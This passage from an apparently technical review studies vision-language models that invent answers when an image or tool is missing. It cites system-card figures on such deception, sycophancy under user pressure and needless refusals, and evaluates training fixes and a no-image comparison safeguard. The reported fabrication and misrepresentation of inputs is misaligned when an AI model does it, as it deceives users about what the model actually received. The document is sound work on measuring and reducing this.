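| Missing image, first version | 87 | 9 | – | – |
| Missing image, strict output format | – | – | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient output format | – | – | 34.1 | 54 |
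| Browsing tool returns errors | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI removed important content from user requests, disabled tools and set impossible coding tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting it could not do the task. The result is encouraging, but the two models also differ in other ways, and the test closely resembles the training.

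OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 invented answers more often than GPT-5.1, and attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer". Saying that the chart is missing would break that instruction, and GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format. The strict format doesn't explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under the lenient format. GPT-5.1's rate was also nearly the same under both formats, so a strict format does not force a model to invent an answer. The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret, since OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grader between the two cards.

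Other measures of honesty would not have shown the change. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, and the deception rate when the browsing tool was broken hardly moved. A laboratory therefore can't infer how a model handles missing images from how it handles other missing inputs.

Strict formats also affect published research. When Asadi and colleagues ran six benchmarks without images, the prompts for five of them stated that the model "MUST select exactly one answer", and the prompt for the sixth, on radiology, allowed at most three words. The model may have given some of its answers because the format required them. But mirages were still common on a separate set of open-ended questions that had no such instructions. A developer who needs an integer or a single letter can remove the conflict by reserving one value for "no usable image".

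OpenAI's later cards give this test less prominence. The contents of the GPT-5.4 card and of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) list no missing-image test, and their vision sections cover only harmful requests that combine text and images. The GPT-5.6 card also uses replays of past conversations to forecast how often the model will misbehave in ChatGPT, but leaves out conversations with images. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again covers only harmful requests. That card plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, so that a model can't look better just by refusing more, and the same kind of chart would suit missing images.

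Anthropic has a related test for what it calls input hallucinations, in which a model misrepresents what it has received. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one set of prompts requires tools the model does not have. The other, called "missing context", refers to absent attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. The score is the share of replies without an input hallucination. This test covers more kinds of failure than removing charts does, including a broken template that sends the model the words "insert report here". A matching set of prompts with the attachments in place would show whether a model had merely learned to say that attachments are missing.

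### Answering only the better half

A developer who can't retrain a model can have it answer only the questions it is most likely to get right. This is called selective prediction, and the share of questions answered is called coverage. Hong and Quan rank each model's 1,000 questions by its blank-image scores and measure accuracy on the top half. Their combined ranking uses LAD for perceptual blindness, VNS for language shortcuts, and the sum of the two for visual sycophancy and robust refusal. All the answers come from the original photographs.

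| Model | All questions (%) | Random half | Top half by LAD | Top half by VNS | Top half, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8 | 75.2 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
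| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 66.0 | 66.2 |

The combined ranking raised accuracy by 4.7 points on average, compared with 2.4 for LAD alone and 4.1 for VNS alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 9.5 points, Pixtral-12B lost 0.7, and Llama-3.2-11B stayed about the same. The score on a random half of 1,000 questions would usually be within 3 points of the full score, so the results for Pixtral-12B, Llama-3.2-11B and Phi-3.5-Vision are compatible with no effect, while the gains for the other six models are too large to be due to chance.

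The combined ranking adds little to VNS. VNS alone did better on three models, and LAD alone did better on three others. Hong and Quan do not compare their scores with the most obvious alternative, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell whether the extra runs with black images are worth doing.

The method also fits poorly with their view that abstaining is warranted only for perceptual blindness. If the ranking compares the three kinds of score directly, every pair that passed both thresholds scores above 2.5, while perceptually blind pairs score at most 1.5 and language shortcuts at most 1.0. Only 32% of Molmo2-4B's pairs passed both thresholds, so the other 18% needed to make up half would then all come from perceptual blindness. The model still gained 5.3 points.

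Whether selective prediction is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 721 of the 1,000 questions right. The answered half contained 408 right answers and 92 wrong ones, so the withheld half contained 313 right and 187 wrong. Withholding those answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.67 times (313/187) as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for medical scans but probably isn't for sorting holiday photographs.

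### Why two attempts at preference training failed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these experiments, scales the difference. The loss starts at 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so DPO can lower it mainly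 by making rejected replies less probable.

Hong and Quan tried this twice on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first run, they used 3,087 pairs labelled as visual sycophancy, with the model's reply to the photograph as the preferred response and its reply to the black image as the rejected one. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the blind shortcut rate rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They conclude that the model memorised the preferred text without learning to use the image.

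A simpler explanation may be the labels, which came from the old rule that counted refusals as visual sycophancy. On the main test set, about 65% of this model's pairs with that label were refusals. If the training data were similar, about 2,000 of the 3,087 rejected replies were refusals, including statements that the image was black. The training would then have taught the model to avoid the behaviour it was supposed to encourage.

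The scores after training fit this explanation. The Competition Score rose from 1.42 to 4.00, which means the tokens of the best refusal anchor had an average probability of at most about 2% even with a black image. LAD rose from 3.85 to 9.04, so a developer who monitored only LAD would have thought the model had become much better at registering blank images.

In the second run, the preferred replies were chains of reasoning that reached the right answer, and the rejected ones were the original hallucinated answers. Overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points, to 61.4%. It rose by 24 points on questions requiring outside knowledge but fell from 85.4% to 46.3% on yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Hong and Quan explain that the model had learned that "no" was the safer answer.

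Too many "no" answers can't fully explain the lost accuracy. In the standard version of these yes/no questions, half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always said "no" would score 50%, above the 46.3% observed. The model also became less cautious when it received an unrelated photograph, asserting absent objects in 49.2% of cases, up from 15.1%. The totals also imply that accuracy on spatial and counting questions fell by an average of roughly 7 or 8 points.

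These runs are therefore weak evidence about whether training can work. Better pairs would rank a refusal above an invented answer for a black image, and a correct answer above a refusal for a photograph. The second kind guards against needless refusals. OpenAI's results with GPT-5 suggest that training can change this behaviour, as does the retraining in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which stopped models from making up answers to blank frames.

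### Comparing the reply with a no-image reply

Asadi and colleagues propose a safeguard that works while the model is in use. A controlling program sends a model the question with the image, then repeats the query with altered inputs, with different wording, and without the image. If the model gives the same reply with and without the image, the program treats that reply as a possible mirage. They report that a companion study of heart diagnosis used such a system to reduce the mirage rate to zero while preserving diagnostic accuracy, even though the individual models still produced mirages.

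The comparison is good at detecting a lost file. Neither run has an image in that case, so the replies should match and trigger the warning. Checking that the file arrived takes less compute and is more reliable for that fault, but it can't detect an image that arrives and doesn't influence the answer.

A model that uses the image properly can also give the same reply with and without it. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions correctly from the images and always says "yes" without them. If half of the correct answers are "yes", the program would flag 50 correct replies. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated photograph, or comparing probabilities instead of words, would remove many of these false flags.

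Even when the two replies differ, the one given with the image may be wrong. A model that always refuses without an image will pass the comparison whenever it answers with one, including when it misreads the image. The safeguard also needs at least twice as much computation, and developers who use it have to decide what to do with flagged replies. Withholding them all would turn every false alarm into a needless refusal, so it may be better to ask the user to confirm the image or to send the question to a second model.

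### Which repair fits which category

| Category | Repair it suggests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | A better image encoder | Very weak: probes detect the blank image inside every model tested |
| Language shortcut | Better integration of visual features into the language model | Weak: no direct trial, and some shortcuts are correct answers |
| Visual sycophancy | Changes to decoding or post-training | Moderate for training on missing inputs, but none that the category predicts which models will benefit |
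| Robust refusal | None for blank images, but a check for needless refusals of photographs | Follows from the definition of robust behaviour |
| User-pressure sycophancy | Training against giving in to false claims | Moderate for text, little for images |

Training the model to report blank images would be an easier first step against perceptual blindness than giving it a new encoder, because the signal that an image is blank already reaches the language model. Nobody has tested this on Molmo2-4B, the model with most of the cases.

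The closest evidence on repairing language shortcuts comes from a different test, in which Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the relevant object. This corrected about a quarter of the errors where they had found unused evidence with probes. Before trying a repair that forces the model to use the image, a developer should remove the questions that can be answered without one, since the repair could make those answers worse.

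The evidence for post-training comes partly from the Qwen3-VL models, which have a low rate of invented answers but differ from their predecessors in several ways, and partly from OpenAI's training for GPT-5. GPT-5.2's results show that later models may lose such an improvement, so developers need to repeat the missing-image test with every release.

To reduce sycophancy under user pressure, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for GPT-5 Thinking. These figures don't measure whether the models keep a correct reading of a picture when a user disputes it, or whether they still accept corrections when the user is right.

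Testing whether the categories help in choosing a repair would require applying the same repair to models with different diagnoses. If training on blank images helped Pixtral-12B, where visual sycophancy dominates, much more than Molmo2-4B, the distinction between their categories would have practical value. If it helped both equally, the blind shortcut rate alone would have been enough to choose that repair.
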